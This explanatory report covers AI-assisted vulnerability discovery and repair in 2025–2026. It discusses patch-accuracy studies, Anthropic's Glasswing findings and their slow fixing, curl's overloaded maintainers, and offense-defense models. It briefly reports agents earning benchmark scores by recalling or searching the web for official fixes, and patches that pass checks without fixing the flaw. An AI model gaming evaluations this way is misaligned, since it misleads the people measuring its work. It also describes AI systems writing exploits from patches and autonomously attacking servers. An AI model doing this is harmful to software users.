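PatchIsland also uses its patches to recognize duplicate crash reports. If an existing patch stops a new crash, the system assumes that the crash has the same cause as the one the patch was written for and drops the new report. This works well when the patch is correct, but a patch that suppresses many crashes without fixing their causes could lead the system to discard reports of other flaws.

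### How far the error rate has fallen

In February 2026, Team Atlanta repeated the laboratory test on the same 63 flaws with ten combinations of agent program and model, and reviewed all 630 patches by hand. The best combinations correctly fixed about 45 flaws, compared with 33 for Claude Code in the earlier test. About 20% of the patches that passed their automatic checks were wrong, down from 38%, though the figure was about 40% for the weakest combination. The model mattered more than the agent program.

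The real improvement may be somewhat larger, since the older tool had three runs per flaw and the newer ones had one. Having only one run also makes small differences between the ten combinations unreliable.

Two later studies also compared older and newer models. The table shows how many of the patches that passed the basic checks failed a stricter one. The PatchBench figures are calculated from its published pass rates for two models, both running in the OpenHands agent program.

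| Stricter check | Older model | Wrong | Newer model | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review (Team Atlanta) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38% | Best of ten combinations | about 20% |
| Developers' own tests (Le and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 44% | Claude Opus 4.7 | 33% |
| Extra inputs, output comparison and tests (Shen and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 56% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% |

All three studies show clear progress, but in each, a substantial share of the newer models' patches are still wrong. The rows aren't comparable because Shen and colleagues deliberately chose flaws that are hard to locate, while Le and colleagues used developers' tests that also enforce design choices, so a secure patch can fail them.

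Checking whether a patch stops the original PoV is now nearly useless for telling good agents from bad ones. With OpenHands, GPT-5 stopped 96% of the original PoVs and GPT-5.6 Sol stopped 98%, but they solved only 42% and 58% of the tasks, respectively.

Agents may also have earned some published scores by recalling or looking up existing fixes. On the existing set of 300 flaws, Shen and colleagues found that about a quarter of the agents' patches closely resembled the developers' original fixes, which the models may have seen in training. These close matches almost disappeared in their own test, for which they moved old flaws into newer versions of the programs and rewrote the surrounding code. Le and colleagues describe an agent that searched the web for the flaw and found the official fix.

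Errors in the test setup can also make an agent look worse than it is. In one of Le and colleagues' cases, the evaluation program counted a correct patch as a failure because it could not merge the agent's improvements to a test file with the developers' later changes to the same file. In one complete run, such conflicts affected about 32% of cases before the researchers corrected for them.

Spending more on each repair has helped very little. When Shen and colleagues raised the limit from $5 to $25 per flaw, the share that Codex solved rose from 59.2% to 61.5%, with no gain beyond $15. The competition systems did worse than the general-purpose agents, even with current models. Buttercup solved 42.7% with GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because its search tool often failed to find the relevant code. At the $5 limit, 67 of the 213 flaws were not solved by any of the 11 agents in the study.

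## 2025–2026: automated flaw-finding in software in use

DARPA's organizers and the patch researchers mostly knew in advance where the flaws were. Software in daily use has no complete list of flaws to check findings against, so someone has to triage each finding by deciding whether it is real and how much it matters. Maintainers then have to accept and release a repair, and users have to install it. AI models have sped up the search for possible flaws far more than any of these later steps.

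Google has built separate systems for finding and patching vulnerabilities. Big Sleep, an AI agent from Google DeepMind and Google's Project Zero security team, searches code for vulnerabilities. CodeMender, which Google DeepMind introduced in October 2025, writes and tests patches. Google's researchers reviewed its patches before sending them to open-source projects.

Anthropic publishes a count of what became of its findings, so the later steps are easier to follow in its case. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview. The aim was to fix important software before attackers had models of similar ability. According to the announcement, the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major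 operating system and web browser.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May 22, states that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Anthropic model. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations to the project, including suppliers of power and water (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

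Outsiders cannot check most of the partners' numbers. The security writer Bruce Schneier complained about this in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), adding that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that something about the data seemed "fishy." Anthropic says it withholds details because publishing unpatched flaws would endanger users. That is a good reason to keep a particular flaw secret for a while, but it means outsiders have to rely on the company for the totals. The open-source part of the project is easier to assess.

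### From 6,202 findings to 75 patches

Anthropic itself used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May 22, the model had reported 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. The table shows what happened to those 6,202 candidates.

| Step | Number by May 22 | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 | Mythos Preview |
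| Checked | 1,752 | Six outside security firms, occasionally Anthropic |
| Found to be real | 1,587 | The same reviewers |
| Real, and still rated high or critical | 1,094 | The same reviewers |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | Anthropic |
| Patched | 75 | Maintainers |
| Announced in a public advisory | 65 | Maintainers |
| Installed by users | Not published | Users and their suppliers |

The largest drop in numbers came before any maintainer saw a report, because nobody had yet checked 72% of the findings. A reviewer had to reproduce each problem, reassess its severity and check for an existing fix, and then someone had to write a detailed report. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Some of the 530 reports skipped this review because certain maintainers had asked to receive findings directly.

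The reviewers rejected about 9% of the reported flaws they checked, which is a good result for a model working without a list of known flaws. But they lowered the model's severity ratings for nearly a third of the real flaws.

Anthropic reports that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include patched flaws, and maintainers had patched one in seven at the time. The difficult ones were probably still open, so the true average is likely to be longer.

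Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most reports were less than 90 days old, the usual period before a finder makes a flaw public. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Many maintainers were also overloaded, and several asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. If the first reason were the main one, most of those flaws should have had patches by the autumn.

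### The count in November

Anthropic updated its figures on November 2. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that outside reviewers had checked 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates. The German site KIberblick, in *Glasswing* (2026), adds that Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects, and that 629 findings had a published fix.

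That is about 12% of the reported findings, though the figure is a little unfair because Anthropic sent more than half of the reports after August. For a fairer comparison, Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings listed 2,096 as reported and another 202 as fixed in its late-summer update, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Even if all 629 fixes belonged to those roughly 2,300 findings, about 73% of them would still have lacked a known fix two months later. Silent fixes may explain some of the gap, but recent reporting dates can't explain most of it.

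Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck draws a harsher conclusion in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He counts only 217 fixes, just 15 more than in September, against nearly 12,000 new findings. KIberblick points out that the 217 are ledger entries marked "fixed," while the 629 include any finding for which the maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. Garrity's own research supports the higher number. He traced 442 CVEs (entries in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities) to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed. The ledger is probably out of date, and the increase of 15 is a poor measure of the pace of repair.

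His doubts about the accuracy rate are better founded. Anthropic says 94.2% of the reviewed findings were valid, up from 91.4% in August. EconoTimes explains that "valid" includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers may choose not to fix. Between the two dates, the number of reviewed findings rose by 1,368 and valid ones by 1,433. New reviews alone cannot add more valid findings than reviewed ones, so Anthropic must have revised some earlier verdicts or changed how it counts.

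Slow review is the larger problem. Over those ten weeks, outside reviewers checked about 20 findings a day while the models added more than 170. At that rate, checking the 31,590 findings still unreviewed on November 2 would take over four years, even if the models found nothing more.

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledges that human validation is the bottleneck. The service, OSS Scanner, started on October 8 and sends findings to projects that sign up, without anyone at Anthropic checking them first. Anthropic had already sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for all findings in bulk. Maintainers get findings sooner this way, but they now have to triage them as well as fix them.

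### One batch of 45 reports

curl, the download tool that also appeared in DARPA's second contest, joined OSS Scanner at the end of October. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, describes the first delivery in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). Early on November 5, the project received an automated email disclosing 45 security vulnerabilities, one of which the scanner had rated medium and 44 low. Each came with a written report and an input or program to reproduce the problem, and many had a suggested patch. The delivery also contained 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg thought that if curl hadn't asked for the scan, other people with AI tools would probably have found and reported the same flaws separately.

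According to VulnCheck, the curl project had made 34 of the 45 reports public by November 9. Of those, it had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and had nine left to assess. It had therefore rejected about three-quarters of the 25 reports it had decided.

That figure and the 94.2% accuracy rate measure different things. At least in the spring, Anthropic's reviewers concentrated on findings that the model rated as serious, whereas nearly all of this batch was rated low. The reviewers and curl also used different criteria. In *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026), Stenberg explains that curl treats a report as "just a bug" if the risk is below its lowest severity level. A reviewer could reproduce such a bug and call the finding valid, while curl says that it isn't a vulnerability. Curl's code has also been searched unusually thoroughly, so a scanner may have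 fewer real flaws left to find there. The batch is a poor basis for judging the scanner in general, but it shows how much sorting a project may have to do.

KIberblick reports that curl received five "confirmed" findings from Mythos in May, and that after hours of checking, only one proved to be a vulnerability, of low severity.

### curl's workload

In September 2025, curl was getting three or four security reports a week. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how its security team of seven handled them. Someone usually replied within an hour. Several members then worked out whether the claim was true, which took hours to days, and most reports did not describe a security problem. For the few that did, the team agreed on a severity with the reporter and wrote a first patch, partly to make sure it understood the flaw.

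A year later, reports arrived faster than this process could handle. In his newsletter *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, Stenberg writes that about ten new reports a day came in over a weekend and the following days, about twenty times the earlier rate. He spent most of the week sorting them. At the time, curl had 13 confirmed vulnerabilities pending, only ten days after a release that had fixed 24.

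Security teams normally keep a reported flaw private until a fix is ready. Since October 26, curl has done this only for high- and critical-severity flaws, and has required anyone reporting a low- or medium-severity flaw to use its public issue tracker. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, writes that the large number of reports was the only reason for the change, and that all the key maintainers felt overloaded. Over 90% of recent submissions had quickly turned out to be below high severity, so the new rule makes most of the work public and lets anyone help assess a report or write the fix.

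This lets attackers read about minor flaws before they are fixed. The risk is reasonable if the ratings are right and other people with AI tools would soon find the same flaws anyway. But a flaw that the team wrongly rates as minor would be public from the start.

AI-written repairs add work too. Stenberg noticed a steep rise in proposed code changes made with AI help, and suspected that some contributors did not understand what their agents had produced. curl now allows each contributor only two open proposals at a time, whether or not they use AI. It makes sense for the project to insist on careful review, since patches in the earlier studies often passed the tests but were still wrong.

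### Results that maintainers welcomed

Despite his complaint, Stenberg accepts that AI can find useful things. In *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), he praises the security company Aisle, whose engineers had used AI tools to examine curl for about a year. The work led to 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other person or group has found in curl. He writes that the project has had "nothing but positive experiences" with Aisle, and credits the company's detailed, accurate findings and the skilled people behind them. Aisle's employees also wrote several dozen changes to curl's code.

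Aisle and OSS Scanner both used AI to search curl for flaws. The difference seems to be that Aisle's engineers did much of the checking and some of the repair, while OSS Scanner left the checking to curl's maintainers. The comparison is imperfect because Aisle had a year to learn what the maintainers count as a vulnerability, and OSS Scanner's first scan came after Aisle and many others had already searched the code.

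KIberblick reports similar results from KIberschutz, its own, much smaller AI search. It found 120 flaws in 15 projects, checked each one before reporting it, and says the projects have since fixed 80% of them. The site has a stake in this comparison, but it admits that checking limits how many flaws it can report.

### More flaws, and different ones

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 30, 2026) looks for the effect of AI on all publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. Disclosures roughly doubled from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. According to Antipov's Russian summary of the report, *ИИ меняет поиск уязвимостей* (2026), the flaws Google considered high-risk rose faster, from 131 to 350, but were still only about 3% of the August total.

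The number of CVEs is a poor measure of danger, because some open-source projects now assign them automatically. Around 5,000 of the year's CVEs up to August mentioned the Linux kernel, and Google knew of none that attackers had used as a zero-day.

Google also compared the flaws it thought AI had probably found with the rest. The figures below cover January to August and come from Antipov and from Mascellino's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026).

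| | Probably found with AI | Other flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 39% | 69% |
| Medium risk | 58% | 28% |
| High risk | 4% | 3% |
| Lets an attacker run code remotely | 50% | 26% |

AI-found flaws were therefore much more likely to be medium risk, but hardly more likely to be high risk. Google thinks that much of the difference comes from where researchers point their agents. Searching critical components will turn up more serious flaws than scanning everything, whatever the agent's ability. The mix of severity ratings can be very different when an agent searches a single program that has already been searched thoroughly. In the curl batch, 44 of 45 findings were rated low.

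AI's share of the overall rise is harder to determine. Google says public data undercounts AI discoveries because finders don't have to mention the tools they used. The 442 CVEs that Garrity traced to Anthropic are about 0.5% of the 93,450 published this year, so the model with the most publicity directly accounts for very little of the increase. Findings by Anthropic's partners may account for more. VulnCheck found a 563% increase in disclosures for Google's Chrome browser and suspects AI tools are the cause, but has no confirmation.

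Garrity also argues that Anthropic's findings matter little to attackers, who have exploited only two of the 442. But Antipov gives Google's exploitation rate for all disclosed flaws as about one in 431. Two cases are too few to show that Anthropic's findings are more dangerous than average, and they are not evidence that the findings are less dangerous.

### Release and installation

A patch protects users only after it is released. curl had published only two high-severity vulnerabilities since 2021, and when a third was reported, the project moved its October release forward to October 14 and kept the details secret until that morning, as Stenberg explains in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). By the release date, the 22 pending vulnerabilities had grown to 24, a record for one release cycle, even though this one lasted six weeks instead of the usual eight. Stenberg also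 maintains three older versions for users who can't move to the newest one, and adapting the fixes to them took 55 patches.

Most people who use curl do so unknowingly, through other products, and depend on the makers of those products to pass the update on. Neither curl nor Anthropic has published how many users have installed any of these fixes. The only general indication is Moody's finding, reported by Infosecurity Magazine in October, that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch. Attackers can be much quicker. In early February, BeyondTrust released a fix for a flaw that an AI system called Hacktron AI had found in its remote-access software. Mascellino reports that attackers were exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure.

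### Whether repair has kept up

Companies have become much faster at fixing their own code. According to the May progress report on Glasswing, a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and business customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans code and proposes fixes, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the product's first three weeks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that total for Anthropic's own systems alongside the 629 fixes in open-source projects. The totals aren't directly comparable because "issues" may include much smaller problems than vulnerabilities, but a company can assign paid staff to its own code and doesn't have to persuade anyone to accept a change.

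Open-source projects have also sped up, but with much less spare capacity. curl fixed a record number of vulnerabilities in a shortened cycle, but its maintainers described themselves as close to their limit. Models now supply many of the patches, which saves some coding time. People at curl still had to decide whether a flaw was real, whether the patch was right and when to release it, and reports piled up at those steps.

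From January 1, 2027, Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them to maintainers and all others after 45, instead of allowing 90 days for both. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) argues that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, so keeping flaws secret for long no longer protects users. The company says it is seeing more such rediscoveries but gives no rate. The ledger's 1,654 duplicates are consistent with this, but the ledger doesn't show how many came from outside finders rather than Anthropic's own repeated scans.

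Anthropic will make exceptions for software that is hard to update and for flaws in internet standards, and the deadlines don't apply to unreviewed OSS Scanner findings. It will also keep agreeing on a pace with maintainers before sending large batches. But some serious flaws have already gone unfixed for longer than the old limit, which was three times as long as the new one (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*). In November, Anthropic gave the maintainers of the affected projects 30 more days, after which it will publish the reports.

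## Whether automation favors attackers or defenders

Publishing flaws sooner protects users only if defenders can act on the information faster than attackers, and both sides now use similar tools. Better tools help both sides find more flaws, which attackers can exploit and defenders can fix, so the overall effect could favor either side. Researchers call this the offense-defense balance, meaning how much a technology helps attackers relative to defenders.

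Researchers have used the phrase "offense-defense balance" for several different things, including relative spending, the damage that attacks cause and how hard attacks are to carry out. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that asking which side the balance favors is probably not very useful, because the goal is to shift it toward defense either way. An easier and narrower question is whether attackers end up with more or fewer usable flaws as both sides get better at finding them. The answer matters for deciding who should get new tools first.

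### More searching on both sides

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argued that whether automation favors attackers or defenders depends on how much both sides are already searching for vulnerabilities. They pointed out that the amount an attacker must spend to win, relative to the defender's spending, can change as both budgets grow. Older accounts often treated this ratio as fixed, so that an attacker might, for example, always have to spend three times as much as the defender. A border wall shows how the ratio can change. Half a wall does little because an attacker can go around it, so completing the wall much more than doubles its value.

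Their model for software counts the attacker's zero-days. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, and measure each side's effort by the number of flaws it can expect to find, *A* for the attacker and *D* for the defender. The attacker's expected number of zero-days is then

E[S] = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share of all flaws the defender has missed.

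Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side finds any given flaw independently with probability *p*. On average, the attacker finds 100·*p*(1 − *p*) flaws that the defender misses. At *p* = 0.1, the attacker finds ten flaws and the defender has found one of those, which leaves nine. At *p* = 0.5, the attacker finds 50 and the defender has found 25 of those, which leaves 25. At *p* = 0.9, the attacker finds 90 and the defender has found 81 of those, which again leaves nine. Better tools therefore help attackers until each side can find half of the flaws, and help defenders after that.

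The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime, that effort doesn't become less productive, and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated to each other. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that reasonable changes to these assumptions did not change the basic pattern. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better at every value of *p*, and if they find exactly the same ones, the attacker has no zero-days.

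Automated tools may well overlap more in the flaws they find than human researchers do. In DARPA's 2016 final, whenever several machines broke into the same service, they had all found the same bug. For this reason, Garfinkel and Dafoe considered the short-run effect of automation ambiguous. They expected automation to clearly favor defense in the long run if defenders could ever find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appeared.

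*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents a later model with almost the opposite pattern. It compares how much one more unit of the attacker's AI increases insecurity with how much one more unit of the defender's AI reduces it. The attacker's AI can erode the value of the defender's, and there is more value to erode as the defender invests more. A defender who starts with an advantage can therefore lose it by investing more. Both models are theoretical, and the difference between their results shows how much depends on the assumptions. Garfinkel and Dafoe's long-run optimism requires that the number of flaws be limited and that fixes remove them permanently.

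### Fixes that users have not installed

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a flaw becomes useless to the attacker once the defender finds it. In practice, it stays useful until the defender writes a fix and users install it. A published fix can also reveal a flaw the attacker had not found, as researchers showed with Microsoft's patches in 2008.

In the example with 100 flaws, if nobody updates the computer, an attacker can still use every flaw it has found, whether or not the defender knows about it. If the attacker can also turn every published fix into an exploit, it can use every flaw that either side has found, which is 100·(1 − (1 − *p*)²) flaws on average.

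| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws usable against an updated computer | Against one that nobody updates, using only the attacker's own finds | Against one that nobody updates, also using published fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 90 | 99 |

If nobody updates a computer, better automated tools keep making it less safe, and improving them further never reverses this. Even the vulnerabilities that defenders discover add to the danger.

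The last column is too pessimistic because attackers can't turn every published fix into an attack, but AI models could already do this with many fixes by mid-2026. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Mythos Preview recent patches for Firefox and for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. They chose flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, so it could not have already seen them.

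The model crashed Windows with 18 of the 21 kernel flaws and produced its first proof of concept in 31 minutes. It built eight distinct kernel exploits, the slowest in about 5.7 hours. From 18 Firefox patches, it built eight exploits that ran the attacker's code. Crashes were much easier to produce than exploits, as in DARPA's 2016 contest, but eight exploits would be more than enough for an attacker.

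Even users who install every update at once can be exposed, because open-source developers often publish a fix in their code some time before they release the version that contains it. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could exploit that delay in Firefox. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, built working exploits for six Firefox releases from fixes that had not yet reached users, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. Firefox has over 200 million users, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, so the cost per potential victim is tiny.

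This was a controlled test, and a real attacker would still have to reach victims and avoid detection. But real attackers are also fast. According to Digital Today, attackers used a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure, and a flaw in Marimo, a programming notebook, in under ten hours. People can write exploits quickly too, so speed alone doesn't prove that AI was involved.

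Defenders can reduce the problem by repairing flaws faster as well as by finding more of them. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) treats these as separate investments, in prevention, which makes a break-in less likely, and in faster response, which makes it shorter. In one scenario, deterring the attacker cost the defender 2.58 units when it could invest in both, and 3.40 when its repair speed was fixed. The amounts are artificial, but the result supports spending some money on releasing and installing fixes, where delays were longest in 2026.

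### Whether flaws run out

The turning point in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model comes only if defenders can find a large share of the flaws. Security researchers disagreed about whether they can long before AI models could help with the search. Eric Rescorla argued in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2005) that attackers were unlikely to find the same flaws as defenders. If so, each flaw that a defender fixes is probably one that no attacker would have used, and looking for flaws does little for security. Rescorla also cited earlier work arguing that the returns from testing a large system diminish quickly once the obvious bugs are gone.

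The opposing view is that flaws are scarce enough for people to keep finding the same ones. The dispute also matters to governments that keep flaws secret for spying. If rivals rarely find the same flaws, keeping them secret does less harm.

Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, one of two 2017 studies that tried to measure rediscovery, examined a stockpile of zero-days for the research organization RAND. It measured the share that other people had independently found and disclosed. According to CyberScoop, that share was 0.87% after 90 days, about 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. An attacker with 100 such flaws would therefore still have had about 94 that no one else had disclosed a year later.

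In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found more overlap, with a rediscovery rate of 12.7% across their data, compared with earlier estimates of 1% to 9%. The rate was 10.8% for Google's Chrome browser between 2009 and 2017, and 21.9% for Android in 2016 and 2017. For both products, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure, so when two people find the same flaw, they often find it at about the same time.

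The two studies measured different things, which may explain much of the gap. The RAND data came from a stockpile of secret exploits, while Herr and colleagues looked at reported flaws in widely studied products. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the RAND collection was small and possibly unusual. It adds that RAND measured how often flaws became public, whereas critics of government secrecy worry more about rivals who find a flaw and keep it secret.

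If discoveries were independent, the rediscovery rate would directly estimate *p*. All of these rates except the 14-year figure are far below 0.5, in the range where better tools help attackers. But flaws differ in difficulty, so two searchers will tend to find the same easy ones, and a rediscovery rate of 20% could mean that searchers have found less than 20% of the flaws. Herr, Ablon and colleagues also recognize in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* that a low rate could mean either that a program has many flaws or that its flaws are hard to find.

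AI has probably raised the rate at which different people find the same flaws, because many now search with the same few models. Anthropic reports more of these rediscoveries but gives no figure. There is better evidence that the flaws had not run out, because Mythos Preview led Mozilla to many more flaws in Firefox than an earlier model had. A larger search may explain some of the increase, but the earlier model had clearly missed most of the flaws that a better one could find.

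Even when one model can find no more flaws in a program, the next model can still find many. Each better model makes more flaws findable, which could return both sides to a situation where more searching helps attackers. Flaws might run out for good only once models stop getting much better at finding them. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) expects the number of reported vulnerabilities to level off eventually, but only after a long time.

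### Attacks in 2026

Evidence from real attacks is harder to interpret than evidence from tests, because successful attackers try not to be noticed. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, from May, described the first zero-day exploit the company believed an attacker had developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks its discovery of the exploit may have prevented this.

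In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that investigators had found an exposed server running exploit_agent, a system that compared popular web applications before and after security updates, wrote exploits for the flaws the updates fixed, and launched them. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that this was the first time Google had seen attackers automate both discovery and exploitation with no human involved.

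The server also held data stolen from victims, so the operator had probably broken into some organizations. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) adds that Google did not say how many attacks succeeded, and that some AI-generated exploits failed. Without a count of attempts and successes, nobody can calculate exploit_agent's success rate. The case does show that attackers had begun to use a method that laboratory tests had found effective.

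Attackers have also adopted AI tools that security professionals built to test their own defenses. Markovic reports that the FBI warned attackers had used one such tool, ARTEX, since at least August against organizations in finance, government, health care and energy. These tools leave recognizable traces, and Google writes that they "trade stealth for velocity."

Zero-day exploitation appears to be rising. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers used 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Markovic says Google counted 22 in August 2026 alone, nearly a quarter of the 2025 total. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicts such a rise before the turning point. But one month could be unusual, and the count includes only detected exploits.

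The largest public test of defenders came in October. On October 21, the developers of PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws with help from OpenAI and Google models, The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites, fearing that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before administrators could update.

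By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but there were no reports of mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). The break-ins show that some exploits worked, but many others in circulation may have been useless. In a passage that mentions the PHP patches, Markovic quotes Google on a flood of "LLM-generated exploits that are claimed to work but don't."

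This is encouraging, but five days is short, and quiet break-ins might have gone unreported. The emergency also got exceptional attention, and large organizations were willing to take sites partly offline. A serious flaw in a less famous program would not get the same response. Lambert reports that the people who respond to such emergencies were under strain that month, and regards this as a sign that the system was working.

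### A lead of six or seven months

If defenders get better models first, they may be able to pass the turning point before attackers reach it. Their lead would last until attackers had models of similar ability. Open-weight models matter most to how long that takes, because developers can monitor or cut off users of models on their own servers, but not people who have downloaded a model.

In October, Barry estimated the gap between open-weight and closed models for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's combined measure of cyber ability, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older open-weight models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models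 on Cyber?* also reports that the gap was six to ten months through most of 2025, so it appears to be shrinking.

If the attacker and defender have different chances of finding each flaw, *a* and *d* respectively, the attacker alone finds 100·*a*(1 − *d*) of the 100 flaws. Suppose both chances start at 0.5, which gives the attacker 25. The defender then gets a better model that finds 90% of the flaws, and the attacker's number falls to five. When the attacker gets the same model, the number rises to nine, still far below 25. A temporary lead can therefore do lasting good if defenders use it to fix what they find and users install the fixes.

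In 2026, defenders mostly did not have enough time. Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview in April, so a lead of six or seven months would have ended in October or November. By early November, most of the findings Anthropic had reported to open-source projects still had no published fix. The Epoch test on Firefox suggests the lead had largely ended for at least one task by late October, when an open-weight model was building exploits from patches, as Mythos Preview had done in June. The tests used different patches and methods, so they can't establish that the two models were equally good.

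The lead is also less secure than the gap between models suggests, because attackers don't have to wait for open-weight models. Exploit_agent used several of the most capable models as well as locally run ones. Matthews reports that criminals steal access to paid AI services and resell it, and that charges on some victims' accounts have exceeded $100,000 in a day.

A defender's lead in model capability may also matter less as models approach the limit of what flaws anyone can find. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that near this limit, defenders can no longer count on having a better model, so the outcome depends on whether the capability itself favors offense or defense. It probably favors defense for flaws that users patch, but a better model gives defenders little protection against unpatched flaws at any level of ability.

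### The case for each side

Defenders' greatest advantage is that one fix can protect every user from every attacker. They can also find and fix flaws before releasing a program, so nobody has to install a patch and attackers have no patch to study. Companies that keep their source code private can search it directly, while outsiders usually have only the compiled program. Developers also know what their programs are supposed to do, which helps them recognize flaws that don't cause a crash.

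Defenders can also slow attackers down. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) gives the examples of requiring human approval for risky actions, limiting the speed of data transfers and locking accounts. Attackers often choose to work slowly to avoid setting off alerts, so an AI system that can act faster may not always benefit from doing so. But in the paper's model, if detection becomes even slightly slower relative to attacks, attackers need exponentially fewer attempts to make at least one breach likely.

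Attackers may need only one flaw. If there are 100 flaws and each side independently finds each one with probability *p* = 0.9, the attacker holds on average nine that the defender has missed, and is almost certain to hold at least one. For the chance of holding at least one to fall to one half, *p* would have to rise to about 0.993. Some targets require more than one flaw, such as Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, where the Stuxnet attack used four Windows zero-days. But even if the average number of zero-days falls sharply, a determined attacker can still have enough.

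Mistakes are also much less harmful for attackers than for defenders. When an AI system writes an exploit that fails, the attacker loses some computing time and perhaps alerts the target. A bad patch can break software for millions of users, and automatic checks still let many bad patches through. Defenders therefore need people to review their systems' patches, while attackers can try many exploits without review and keep the ones that work. Attackers also don't care whether they damage the target's software, and they don't have to wait for a maintainer's approval.

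Attackers can choose the easiest targets. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, says in Matthews' article that they mostly don't use new methods and "are still going after known, unfixed issues," only faster and on a larger scale. This suggests that patching delays mattered more in 2026 than the number of undiscovered flaws.

### Well-staffed and neglected software

For software with enough paid staff and automatic updates, such as the major browsers, there is a strong case that automation favors defenders in the long run. Developers can run new models on the code before release, fix the flaws they find and update most users within days. In the short run, this software is still at risk because each better model reveals flaws in code already in use, and attackers can use AI to build an exploit before even a fast update arrives. Developers could reduce this risk by releasing updates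 sooner after a fix appears in the public code, or by keeping the fix out of that code until release, though the second option would make open-source projects less open.

Neglected software is worse off, and better models alone don't change that. If nobody looks for flaws or fixes them, *D* is zero, and Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula reduces to E[S] = min(*N*, *A*). The attacker keeps every flaw it finds, and its stock grows until it has found them all. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) likewise argues that predictions that defenders will eventually benefit assume they invest in defense, which many poorly resourced organizations may not do.

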